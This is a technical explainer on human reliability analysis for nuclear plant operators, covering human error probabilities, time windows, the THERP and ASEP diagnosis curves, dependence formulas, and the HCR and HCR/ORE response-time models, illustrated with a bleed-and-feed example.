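# Human reliability analysis: estimating operator error when time is short

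## Human error probabilities and the time an operator has

Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies the ways people can fail in a technical system and estimates how probable each failure is. It began in work on nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and analysts have since applied it to air-traffic control, the oil industry and car safety. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a crew fails at a particular action when that action is needed. An HEP of 0.01 means that the crew would fail about once in every hundred times the action is needed. It is not a rate per hour or a score for an individual operator. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, puts typical values for skilled actions at about 0.001 to 0.01, on a scale from 0.00001 for very reliable actions to 1.0 for certain failure.

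Analysts look for the causes of failure mostly in the circumstances and much less in the person. A performance shaping factor is a condition that raises or lowers an HEP, such as a confusing procedure, good training or noise. According to Boring, methods use anywhere from one to about fifty of these factors, and those that use only one use time.

### Why a risk assessment needs the number

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that combines equipment and human failures into accident sequences and gives each sequence a frequency. The analyst lays out a tree of events in which every node has two outcomes. For example, a pump starts or fails to start, and a crew opens a valve or fails to open it. The pump's failure probability usually comes from engineering knowledge. To calculate the sequence's frequency, the analyst also needs the probability that the crew fails, which is called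 the human error probability (HEP).

Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses all its feedwater once in 10,000 years of operation, and the core survives only if the crew then takes one particular action. If the HEP for that action is 0.01, this sequence leads to core damage once in a million years; if it is 0.1, once in 100,000 years. A tenfold increase in the HEP raises the frequency of core damage tenfold because nothing else in the sequence reduces the effect.

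*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator (Kelly and Boring, 2009), cites a 1985 study that attributed 50 to 70% of the risk at nuclear plants to people. The figure is old, and it depends on what counts as human error. Another table in the same course, drawn from 37 operating events, includes design deficiencies and poor maintenance among the errors. By that definition, nearly every machine failure is a human error. This section limits HRA to what the crew does after the trouble has started.

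Analysts study only some of these actions in detail. *Overview of the 2017 Revision to IEEE Standard 1082* (Boring, 2018), which covers the engineering profession's general guide to HRA, describes the usual order of work. The team first puts deliberately pessimistic HEPs into the plant model to see which human actions affect the core. It drops those that have no effect, quantifies the rest with a proper method, and puts the results back into the model. Many methods are available, but there seems to be no firm count. Boring gives 39 in the 2012 paper and more than 60 in the 2018 one, citing the same 2009 review both times.

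Human reliability analysis began in the 1960s, when Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, collected data on human performance to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. In 1962 Swain presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). A US Air Force technique that modelled the probability of error as a function of time dates from 1969, according to Kelly and Boring. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, brought THERP into nuclear power and was the industry's first PRA, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes. Hamza, in *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, points to one sequence in the study, a potential source of radioactive release, whose frequency depends heavily on whether operators align the plant's systems properly. The accident at Three Mile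 Island in 1979 started with a loss of feedwater. Closed valves then kept the emergency feedwater out of the steam generators, and by the NRC's account the operators were at first unaware of the problem. Swain and Guttmann (1980) issued their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* as a draft the following year, and the final version of 1983 became a standard tool of US nuclear regulation.

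### Writing down a failure

The unit of analysis is the human failure event, which is a crew's failure to perform a required action, or to perform it correctly, by a deadline. To define one, the analyst must specify the cue (the alarm, reading or message that signals to the operator that an action is needed), the action, the criterion for success, and the time by which the crew must meet it. Without these details, an event such as "the operator makes a mistake" is too vague to have a probability.

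A 2012 guideline on plant fires from the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, does not allow analysts to give operators credit for acting without a cue, because nothing would prompt them to act. A cue can be an alarm, a plant condition, or a step the crew reaches while following a procedure.

The deadline needs the most care, as the US HRA Empirical Study, which the NRC published in 2016, illustrates. Nine teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in a plant's training simulator. The organisers wrote the failure events themselves so that all nine teams would predict the same thing. Each event took the form "fails to perform X before Y" or "fails to perform X within t minutes", because many methods cannot produce a number without such a deadline. An earlier international study had based a few deadlines on what trainers expected of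 a crew. One was 25 minutes from the rupture of a steam generator tube, whereas a risk assessment would more naturally have used the moment when the steam generator overfills and its relief valve opens. The US organisers thought such deadlines somewhat artificial and tied their own to core damage or measurable plant conditions.

However, those deadlines were estimates, so a crew could keep the plant stable past the deadline, complete the action late without harm, and still be counted as a failure. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a journal account of both studies, warns that several of the criteria were more demanding than those of a normal PRA, so the failure counts are not strictly comparable with PRA values for similar events. An HEP applies only to the failure event exactly as defined. Two HEPs for "failure to start cooling" may differ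 only because one analyst allowed half an hour and another an hour.

Another weakness of this way of writing things down is that it starts from the actions the crew should take, so it captures omissions more readily than harmful extra actions, such as shutting down a working pump because of a false alarm. Boring's 2018 paper describes these errors of commission as no less frequent than omissions, but the original 1997 version of the IEEE guide did not discuss them.

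### The timeline

The time window for an operator action is fixed. It starts with an event, such as a reactor shutdown, and ends when the action can no longer help, typically because the core or a vital component is already damaged. The cue to act comes some time after the event. If the cue is a low-level alarm on a tank, the delay includes the time the tank takes to drain to that level and the time the operator takes to acknowledge the alarm. The crew then notices the signal, diagnoses what is happening and decides what to do, which HRA usually groups together as "diagnosis". Execution follows. In a control room, that may mean turning a few switches, but elsewhere in the plant it can include walking to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective clothing. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides the sequence more finely into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution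 and coordination between teams.

Time available is the whole stretch from the start of the event to the point of no return. Time required is what the crew needs to notice, diagnose, decide and execute. The crew succeeds if the delay before the cue and the time required together fit inside the time available. Turned round, this gives the quantity that many methods actually use:

time left for diagnosis = time available − delay before the cue − execution time

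Sources define "time available" differently, which can cause mistakes. The NRC's fire guideline calls the whole period the "system time window" and uses "time available" only for the part after the cue. If an action has a window of six hours and the cue comes at 90 minutes, the time available is six hours by the definition above and four and a half hours by the guideline's. The two definitions agree only when the cue comes at time zero.

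The point of no return comes from calculations of heat and water flow, and the guideline treats it as a fixed input. The time required comes from simulator sessions, walk-throughs and interviews with operators, and it varies from crew to crew. In the guideline's example, the quickest operators align a valve in 15 to 20 minutes, but records for 65 crews show that all of them finished within 35, so the analyst should use 35 minutes. The choice of figure hardly matters when there are hours to spare, but when the time required is close to the time available, a difference of a few minutes can change whether the action looks likely or impossible.

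Methods turn this timeline into a probability in three ways. Some use a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that a crew has not yet responded after a given time. The analyst works out the minutes left for diagnosis and reads the HEP off the curve. Other methods start from a base probability for the type of task and multiply it by a factor when time is short, or divide it when time is plentiful, just as they adjust for stress or bad procedures. The third way is to use time to test whether the action is feasible. If the crew needs longer than it has, then under the guideline the analyst sets the HEP to 1.0 or leaves the action out of the model. Whether to require a time margin as well is a separate question.

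These approaches rest on different assumptions about what goes wrong. On a curve, failure means responding too late, and nearly every crew succeeds given enough time. This is a reasonable model of a crew working through a procedure under time pressure, but a poor one of a crew that has confidently settled on the wrong diagnosis, because extra minutes may not help. The guideline therefore recommends a curve where available time dominates performance, and warns that a method that ignores an important factor will give results of limited use.

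### Medians, means and the error factor

Nobody knows an HEP exactly, so analysts commonly give a distribution of possible values, usually a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits an estimate such as "about 0.01, give or take a factor of ten", which runs from 0.001 to 0.1 and so can't be written as 0.01 plus or minus a fixed amount.

The error factor states the width of the distribution. It is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, and because the lognormal is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it is also the ratio of the median to the 5th percentile. With σ for the standard deviation of the logarithm and EF for the error factor,

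σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

The mean always lies above the median, because the long tail of high values pulls it up. For a median HEP of 0.01, the arithmetic gives:

| Error factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.03 | 0.012 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.00033 | 0.3 | 0.085 | 8.5 |

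Published HEPs include both medians and means, so readers who compare them carelessly can see a disagreement where there is none. A median of 0.01 with an error factor of 10 is the same estimate as a mean of 0.027 with that error factor. The mean is better suited to a PRA because the means of separate accident sequences add up to the mean of the total, which is not true of medians. The US study's assessors likewise checked the analysts' mean values against the simulator evidence.

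The lognormal distribution is not capped at 1, which becomes a problem when short deadlines push an HEP up. For example, a median of 0.2 with an error factor of 10 gives a 95th percentile of 2, which is not a probability, so the analyst has to truncate the distribution or choose another one. Some methods also fit a lognormal to the response times of different crews. The spread of that distribution describes how crews vary, whereas the error factor of an HEP describes the analyst's uncertainty about a single probability.

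### An example: bleed and feed with 13 or 45 minutes

In a pressurized-water reactor, water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water that feedwater pumps replenish. If all the pumps fail, the steam generators gradually boil dry, and the core, which still produces heat after shutdown, loses its normal cooling. The crew's remaining option is bleed and feed, which means opening relief valves to let hot coolant out of the reactor system and injecting fresh water to replace it. In the US study, this required two actions from the control room: starting the safety injection and opening both relief valves on the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the reactor system's pressure.

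The study had two deadlines for this task, so the "fixed" end of the timeline depended on what the crew did in the first minute. If the crew shut the reactor down by hand before the automatic system did, it had 45 minutes from the shutdown to establish bleed and feed. If it waited for the automatic shutdown, which would come within 50 to 60 seconds, it had 13. Less than a minute's hesitation therefore left the crew with 32 fewer minutes later on. The likely reason is that a reactor at full power boils off the remaining water very fast.

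The windows of 13 and 45 minutes come from the study. The other inputs are stipulated, so that every method has the same case to work on:

- a clear cue arrives at time zero;
- the median time for diagnosis is 5 minutes;
- execution takes 3 minutes.

That leaves 10 minutes for diagnosis in the short window and 42 in the long one.

The stipulated cue makes the task easier than it was in the simulator. In the simulator, one auxiliary pump showed full flow, but none of its water reached the steam generators because of an open valve whose position the crew could not see from the control room. The crew had to realise that the reassuring reading was false. The simulator runs also gave no result for the 13-minute window, because all four crews shut the reactor down by hand.

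The median diagnosis time is 5 minutes, so half of all crews take longer, and some may still be working when the short window closes at 10 minutes. The HEP depends on the fraction of crews that have not finished the diagnosis by minute 10, or by minute 42 for the longer window. That fraction cannot be calculated from the median alone.

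## Diagnosis curves set by expert judgement: THERP and ASEP

THERP uses one ready-made curve, tabulated by Swain and Guttmann, for the probability that a crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given number of minutes. The calculation does not account for how long crews typically take to make the particular diagnosis.

### How THERP divides a task

Analysts who use THERP quantify diagnosis and execution separately. For diagnosis, they treat the control room crew as one unit and start from time alone. For execution, they break the work into small steps, such as following a written instruction or picking the right switch, and draw a tree in which each step can succeed or fail. According to Kelly and Boring, analysts then find the handbook table that best fits each step and take a nominal HEP and an error factor from it. They multiply this HEP by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10, depending on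 the stress, the type of task and the operator's experience. They also adjust for dependence, the change in one failure's probability once another failure has occurred. The HEP for execution is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure. Kelly and Boring add that analysts often misapply THERP by putting a number on the whole task without modelling its steps.

The clock for diagnosis starts at a compelling signal that something is abnormal, usually a pattern of alarms, according to Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA*. Swain and Guttmann assumed that the crew is certain to notice that there is some problem. The diagnosis HEP covers only the failure to work out in time what the problem is. For a single event, the nominal table in the final 1983 handbook has these values:

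| Minutes for diagnosis | Median HEP | Error factor | Lower to upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 to 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 30 | 0.000003 to 0.003 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra ten minutes cuts the HEP tenfold. After 30 minutes the curve flattens, and the next tenfold reduction takes another half hour. The table has separate entries for a second or third event that begins while the crew is still dealing with the first, which as a working rule means within ten minutes.

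### Where the curve came from

In *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability*, Jung, Kim and Park (2024) trace the curve to expert judgement and note that analysts still use it widely more than four decades later. The curve was not fitted to measured response times. Its values also look like products of judgement, since each is a power of ten at a round number of minutes.

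Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that they had little data. In remarks that Chandler and colleagues reproduce, they say that most of the handbook's HEPs are derived, some by extrapolating from performance measures that may be only marginally related to the task and others from their own best judgement. They called their heavy reliance on judgement "a regrettable state of affairs" and wanted to replace it with a large data bank on nuclear plant tasks.

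The diagnosis curve seems to have weaker empirical support than the rest of the handbook. Kelly and Boring list reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing as sources of THERP's data, alongside expert estimates. Slides on THERP by the consultancy Jensen Hughes list the empirical basis of its HEPs as a strength, but the diagnosis curve as something that needs improvement. According to the slides, THERP's own documentation describes the curve as "wildly speculative". The curve's error factors are also large, and at 60 minutes the upper bound is 900 times the lower one.

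Even with better data, a curve whose only input is time could not distinguish between causes of failure. A crew whose procedure is ambiguous gets the same HEP as a crew that is merely slow if both have the same amount of time. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) therefore rules out using a simple time-reliability curve by itself for any application that has to examine why people fail.

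The curve also does not apply easily to other settings. Swain and Guttmann excluded computer-based displays and controls from the handbook, and Jung and colleagues have worked on a curve for plants that now have them. Chandler and colleagues doubt that values based on nuclear time scales, where recovery often takes hours or days, suit a spacecraft's ascent or docking. They also report a comment from an analyst on the Space Shuttle's risk assessment, who compared THERP with simulator data for four or five events and found its HEPs consistently too high. This evidence is weak, but it fits the general view that THERP is fairly pessimistic.

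### ASEP, the shortened procedure

In 1987 Swain published a simplified version of THERP called ASEP, after the Accident Sequence Evaluation Program. He meant it for systems analysts with little training in human reliability, who needed error probabilities of the right order of magnitude and lacked the resources for a full THERP analysis. ASEP has separate procedures for tasks before and after an accident begins. In both, the analyst can start with cruder screening values and move to nominal values for the actions that turn out to matter. THERP already had screening tables for diagnosis and for rule-based actions.

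For tasks after an accident begins, the analyst works out the time left for diagnosis and uses a curve like THERP's to convert it into a nominal HEP. If the instruments the crew needs are missing, inaccurate or misleading, the analyst assigns an HEP of 1.0 instead. The HEP is also 1.0 for carrying out a critical action that has no written procedure, unless the action is an ordinary skill of the trade.

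The analyst then adjusts the diagnosis HEP for training by moving it to one of the bounds. The upper bound applies if any one of these conditions holds:

- training does not cover the event;
- operators practised it only when they first qualified for their licences;
- interviews show that some operators do not know the pattern of signals that goes with it.

The lower bound has stricter conditions. The event must be a well-recognised classic (such as the Three Mile Island accident), the operators must have practised it in their simulator refresher training, and interviews must show that all of them recognise the signals and know what to do or which procedure to follow. The nominal value applies in all other cases.

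These rules can matter as much as the time available. With 10 minutes for diagnosis, a crew that meets all the conditions for the lower bound gets an error probability of 0.01, and a crew that has never practised the event gets 1.0. The error factor originally expressed uncertainty about a single probability, but the rules also use it to measure the effect of training. There is no obvious reason why the uncertainty and the training effect should be the same size.

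For execution, ASEP replaces THERP's tree of small steps with a short table. In a step-by-step task the operator works through a procedure one item at a time, while a dynamic task also involves making decisions and keeping track of several things at once. The first two columns of numbers are Swain's medians, each with an error factor of 5, and the last column is their product.

| Critical action | First operator fails | Second person fails to catch it | Both fail |
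|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step, moderately high stress | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Dynamic, moderately high stress | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Step-by-step, extremely high stress | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Dynamic, extremely high stress | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The values of 0.02 and 0.05 equal a base of 0.01 multiplied by THERP's factors of 2 and 5. For the last row, Swain noted that the second person's HEP should in theory be higher than 0.5, perhaps 0.75, but he judged that any increase would be unduly pessimistic. The second person counts only if the error can still be corrected at that point.

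The NRC compared these execution values with the results of operators' requalification exams. On average, the values were too high by a factor of about two, but the small ones showed little or no bias. The comparison did not test the diagnosis curve.

### The example with 10 and 42 minutes

In the bleed-and-feed example, the short window leaves 10 minutes for diagnosis, and the nominal table gives a median HEP of 0.1. The long window leaves 42 minutes, which falls between two rows of the table. Analysts read such values off a graph. Joining the tabulated points with straight lines on log-log axes gives a median of about 0.0003, roughly 1/300 of the HEP for the short window.

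A PRA requires mean probabilities. For the short window, the error factor is 10, so the mean is 2.7 times the median, or about 0.27. This figure is somewhat too high because 5% of the distribution lies above 1.0. The mean falls to about 0.21 if the analyst counts those values as 1.0, or to 0.17 if the analyst discards them. For the long window, the error factor is between 10 and 30, so the mean is between 0.0009 and 0.003, a threefold difference that comes from the choice of error factor alone.

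Now suppose that the estimate of the window is wrong by five minutes, perhaps because the steam generators boil dry sooner than the heat calculation predicted. Reading the curve in the same way gives these medians:

| Estimated time for diagnosis | Five minutes less | As estimated | Five minutes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 42 minutes | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

Across the ten-minute spread, the HEP changes seven- or eightfold for the short window and little more than twofold for the long one. Chandler and colleagues consider ASEP's HEPs highly reproducible once the response time is given. That is true, but analysts can still disagree about the response time. If two analysts apply the method correctly but their response times for a short window differ by five minutes, their HEPs will differ severalfold.

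The curve also fits the crews in the example badly. Half of them are still working on the diagnosis after 5 minutes, but the curve gives a probability of only 0.2 at that point. It describes faster crews, and the analyst can correct for this in ASEP only by jumping to a bound.

If the analyst treats starting the injection and opening the valves as a single step-by-step action under moderately high stress, with a second person checking, the execution HEP is 0.004. Adding this to the diagnosis HEP gives a total of about 0.104 when the crew has 10 minutes to diagnose the event, nearly all of it from diagnosis. With 42 minutes, the total is about 0.0043, and diagnosis contributes less than a tenth. If the analyst instead judges the stress to be extremely high, the 42-minute total rises to about 0.025, so when a crew has plenty of time, the judgement about stress matters far more than the diagnosis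 curve.

All this assumes that the cue is clear, as the example stipulates. The actual simulator run included a false flow reading. An analyst who applied ASEP's rule on misleading instruments literally to that reading would have set the HEP to 1.0 for either window, although other readings arguably still supported the right diagnosis.

### How much a second operator helps

If two operators failed independently, each with an HEP of 0.02, both would fail once in 2,500 times. Real colleagues share the same displays, procedure and training, and one may simply trust the other. THERP handles this with five levels of dependence. Let k be the HEP of the later action on its own. If the earlier action has failed, the later one fails with probability:

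- zero dependence: k
- low dependence: (1 + 19k) / 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6k) / 7
- high dependence: (1 + k) / 2
- complete dependence: 1

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula:

probability of the later failure = a + (1 − a) × k

The degree of dependence, a, is 0 for zero dependence, 5% for low, 14.3% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. It can be read as the share of cases in which failure of the first action guarantees failure of the second. In the remaining cases, the second action has its ordinary chance of failing.

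An operator might have a 0.02 probability of failing at a step, and a colleague who checks the step might have the same probability of failing if working independently.

| Dependence | Colleague fails, given the first failure | Both fail | Improvement over one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 50-fold |
| Low | 0.069 | 0.0014 | 14-fold |
| Moderate | 0.16 | 0.0032 | 6-fold |
| High | 0.51 | 0.010 | 2-fold |
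| Complete | 1 | 0.02 | none |

Even low dependence removes most of the benefit that independence would give. Under the formulas, even a colleague who would be perfect alone (k = 0) can improve reliability at most 20-fold under low dependence, 7-fold under moderate and 2-fold under high. ASEP's values for a second person are in line with this. If the checker alone would be as reliable as the first operator, a value of 0.2 implies about 18% dependence, and 0.5 implies nearly 50%.

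Applying the same credit for a second operator to the diagnosis HEP would count that operator twice, because the nominal curve is for the whole control room crew and already includes the benefit of colleagues.

Choosing the level is largely a matter of judgement. Swain and Guttmann wrote that there are no hard and fast rules, but they pointed to the time between the tasks as a key factor. Kelly and Boring explain that when high stress makes both operators more error-prone, it raises both HEPs but does not by itself make one failure depend on the other. Stress creates dependence if it changes how the crew works together, for example if operators start leaving decisions to the shift supervisor. Dependence can also make a second failure less likely, as when the first sets off an alarm that makes people more careful with the next task. The five formulas leave out that possibility, since each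 gives a probability of at least k.

### Re-estimating dependence in 2026

The handbook gives no basis for the values of 5%, 14.3% and 50%, and Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park, who presented preliminary results at a conference in July 2026, point out that analysts have used these values unchanged for over forty years. They set out to estimate the parameter *a* from experiments in which people failed at successive actions.

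Their data come from a programme of Idaho National Laboratory that tested 36 student operators and 36 professionals on simplified simulators. They used only the students, because the professionals hardly ever made mistakes on such a simple simulator. The task was to raise a reactor from 2% to 50% power by following a written procedure. For each pair of actions, Yang and Park counted the trials in which the earlier action failed (w) and those in which both failed (m). Solving the general formula for a gives:

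a = (m − wk) / (w × (1 − k))

They set negative results to zero. The eight pairs they list have degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level, and two are at 100%.

The numbers of trials and failures are too small to show that THERP underestimates dependence. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and the earlier action failed in about one to five of them. One of the values of 100% comes from a single student who failed at both actions. The eight listed pairs also cannot serve as a sample of typical dependence, because each has at least one double failure, and a pair without any would have come out at zero.

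The choice of k also pushes the estimates up. k is the HEP of the later action without any influence from earlier failures. Yang and Park could not get it from their data, so they used 0.001, the nominal value for actions in a later NRC method called SPAR-H. The students were much less reliable than that, failing step 8.4 of the procedure in about a third of trials. For the pair in which step 8.4 is the later action, Yang and Park report a degree of dependence of 53%. Using the students' own failure rate of one third as k lowers this to 30%. That failure rate probably already includes some dependence, so the true figure may lie between 30% and 53%, but a good part of the apparent dependence could be due to students finding the step difficult.

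Yang and Park also looked for what drives dependence, using a regression on six features of each pair of actions, which together explained 37% of the variation. Dependence was lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the display, which makes sense if a shared screen links the errors. It was higher when the actions involved different kinds of mental work. Yang and Park suggest that a diagnosis and the action that follows from it form one continuous task, so an error in the first carries over into the second.

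These results concern one person who makes two mistakes in a row. They do not measure whether a second operator would have caught the first mistake, so the 2-fold to 50-fold range for a colleague's help still depends on the levels that Swain and Guttmann assumed. The estimation formula is the more useful contribution for now, and anyone with larger counts of failures could also apply it to pairs of operators.

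## Response-time curves fitted to simulator crews: HCR and HCR/ORE

In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) sponsored the Human Cognitive Reliability model (HCR). Unlike the THERP curve, HCR measures time relative to how fast crews work. The analyst divides the time left for diagnosis by the median time crews need for it. In the bleed-and-feed example the median is 5 minutes, so the ratio is 2 for the short window of 10 minutes and 8.4 for the long window of 42 minutes.

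### Skill, rule and knowledge

HCR has three curves, one for each kind of mental work. Skill-based behaviour is close to automatic, rule-based behaviour follows a known procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning without a ready-made rule. The curves are Weibull distributions, a flexible family that engineers often use for times to failure:

probability of no response = exp{ −[ (t / T − B) / A ]^C }

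Here t is the time left for diagnosis and T is the median response time. When t is less than B times T, the probability of non-response is 1, because no crew responds that fast. The table lists the values usually quoted for the constants and the results they give for the example.

| Behaviour | A | B | C | 10 minutes | 42 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
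| Rule-based | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00004 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.002 |

All three curves pass through 0.5 at the median, by definition, and then separate. Emergency procedures cover bleed and feed, so an analyst would probably call the task rule-based. Another analyst might argue that a crew with a false flow reading has to reason its way to the answer, and choose the knowledge-based curve. At 10 minutes the choice hardly matters, but at 42 minutes it changes the HEP by a factor of about 40.

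The analyst could also adjust the median response time for the operators' experience, their stress, and the quality of the displays and controls.

### What the simulator experiments tested

EPRI then tested these assumptions in the Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE). The experimenters timed crews in training simulators at eight US plants, four with pressurized-water reactors and four with boiling-water reactors. They used 14 scenarios for the pressurized-water reactors and 16 for the boiling-water reactors. They repeated some scenarios at several plants and observed several crews at each plant.

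Simulator experiments did not support most of HCR's distinctive features. Dawson (2007), in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, an MIT thesis that compares three HRA methods, notes that the data did not support the grouping into skill, rule and knowledge. The NRC adds that the experiments failed to support the adjustments for experience, stress and interface quality, and concludes that the original HCR model is no longer defensible. The failure to confirm these particular adjustments doesn't show that stress has no effect on operators, and a simulator is in any case a poor place to study the stress of a real accident.

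The relation between the cue and the action did make a difference. EPRI distinguished five patterns, and analysts can put three of them on a time curve. For each of these three, the experimenters estimated σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the response time, which measures how much crews differ. With a σ of 0.4, the slowest 5% of crews take at least 1.9 times the median time, and with a σ of 0.7, at least 3.2 times. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

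| What the crew has to do | σ, pressurized-water | σ, boiling-water |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to an alarm or reading | 0.57 (0.26–0.88) | 0.70 (0.40–1.00) |
| Wait until a reading passes a set value, then act | 0.38 (0.07–0.69) | 0.58 (0.20–0.96) |
| Act before a reading reaches a critical value | 0.77 (too few data) | 0.75 (0.59–0.91) |

The spread is smallest where crews have to wait for the plant, possibly because the plant then determines when every crew can act. The spread in the last row is large partly because crews choose when to act. In the NRC's example, crews must inject a neutron-absorbing liquid before a pool of water reaches 110 °F. Some inject at once, and others wait until the water is almost that hot. Crews that wait have long response times even if they understood the situation quickly.

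Medians also differed considerably. For isolating a damaged steam generator after a tube rupture, they averaged 500 seconds but ranged from 220 to 1,021. An analyst who uses the average from these experiments for a particular plant could therefore be wrong about its median by a factor of two, apart from any error in the spread.

### The lognormal curve that replaced HCR

EPRI's successor method, HCR/ORE, keeps the division by the median and drops the Weibull curves. Analysts assume that response times follow a lognormal distribution. The probability that a crew has not responded by the end of the time left for diagnosis is the share of that distribution beyond the deadline:

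probability of no response = 1 − Φ[ ln(t / T) / σ ]

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the expression in square brackets is the number of standard deviations between the median crew and the deadline. For 10 minutes, ln(10/5) is 0.69. Dividing by a σ of 0.4 puts the deadline 1.73 standard deviations above the median, and 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

| σ | 10 minutes | 42 minutes |
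|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.00009 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.001 |

The middle row uses the average σ for pressurized-water reactor crews responding to a plain alarm, the case closest to the example. Its results are not far from the THERP curve's 0.1 and 0.0003.

EPRI recommends that a plant run its own crews through the scenario and calculate the median and σ from their times. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology* describes OPERAS, software that collects such data from simulators automatically. If a plant cannot time its own crews, its analysts may ask operators for estimates or, as a last resort, use the general ORE data. EPRI concedes that operators rarely know how long they would take, except for a few prompt actions. They may know better at what temperature or water level they would act, and the analyst can convert that into minutes with a calculation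 of heat and water flow.

An error in the median response time matters most when the window is short. With a σ of 0.4 and a 10-minute window, the HEP rises from 0.04 to 0.24 if the true median is 7.5 minutes instead of 5.

The analyst finally adds an HEP for execution. EPRI took its execution values, which range from 0.01 to 0.03, from older simulator data, and advises dividing them by five unless the controls are badly labelled or have similar faults. The result, 0.002 to 0.006, is far larger than the diagnosis HEP for the long window. The total can therefore look ordinary even when the diagnosis HEP is an implausible value such as 0.00000005, and a reviewer who checks only the total won't notice the problem.

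### The tail that no crew has reached

Raising σ from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the HEP fourfold for the 10-minute window and more than 20,000-fold for the 42-minute window. The experiments gave a σ range of 0.26 to 0.88 for a plain alarm in a pressurized-water reactor. Across that range, the 42-minute HEP runs from about 10⁻¹⁶ to 0.008, which is too wide to be of much use as an estimate.

The crews' times are far shorter than 42 minutes. Under the lognormal assumption, 95% of crews finish the diagnosis within 9.7 minutes if σ is 0.4, and within 15.8 minutes if it is 0.7. In a test of twenty crews, about one on average would exceed the 95% time. The analyst's claims about minute 42 therefore come entirely from the mathematical shape of the curve. Directly confirming a value like 0.00000005 would take tens of millions of trials.

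Curves that agree in the middle of the data can still differ widely at longer times. A lognormal with σ set to 0.58 gives the same HEP as HCR's old rule-based curve at 5 and 10 minutes. At 42 minutes the two differ about threefold, which most risk assessments could tolerate. A lognormal matched to the skill-based curve at the same two points needs a σ of 0.33, and at 42 minutes those two differ by a factor of more than 30,000. Data from twenty crews could not distinguish the curves in either pair.

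EPRI argued that the lognormal distribution fitted the ORE data "reasonably well". The NRC accepts that it may, but points out that the data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check this assumption, on which every HCR/ORE result depends. Even a full release would show only how well the curve fits the times that crews took.

EPRI warns in its documentation that extending the lognormal curve to long time frames could be "extremely optimistic". For a first screening of actions, it supplies a more cautious curve, with an HEP of 0.5 at twice the median and a floor of 0.01 from ten times the median onwards. In the example, this gives 0.5 for the short window and between 0.01 and 0.1 for the long one. Moving to the detailed curve then cuts the long-window HEP from more than 0.01 to 0.00000005, a large reduction to make without any new evidence about slow crews.

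### Slow crews and mistaken crews

Even if response times were exactly lognormal, the HEP could still be far too low. Like other time curves, HCR/ORE counts only late responses as failures. The NRC describes this as assuming, in essence, that diagnosis cannot fail if the crew has enough time.

Dawson explains that the data behind the curves leave out crews that misdiagnosed the event and were on the wrong path. With those crews included, he argues, the true curve would fall at first and then level off at the probability of a lasting misdiagnosis. One can write this as a mixture. Let q be the share of crews that settle on a wrong diagnosis and do not correct it within the window:

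HEP for diagnosis = q + (1 − q) × probability of no response

If q is 0.01 and σ is 0.4, the HEP for a 10-minute window rises from 0.04 to 0.05, which is a small change. For a 42-minute window it rises from 0.00000005 to 0.01, nearly 200,000 times as much. The lognormal curve is therefore a reasonable tool for short windows, where the HEP depends mainly on the crew's speed. For long windows the HEP depends almost entirely on q, and the response times of successful crews provide almost no information about q.

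The value of 0.01 is only an illustration, but crews do go wrong in this way. Dawson recounts a simulator test in which analysts tried to provoke mistakes during a reactor coolant leak. They gave the crew failed pressure indicators, and the crew stopped the injection pumps too early. One operator had realised that an indicator might have failed but did not say so. The analysts had also disabled the alarm for an empty water tank, expecting the crew to run the pumps dry, but this did not work because the crew was watching the tank level. A test of one crew in a scenario built to mislead it can't provide a failure rate, but it does show a failure that was not caused by slowness.

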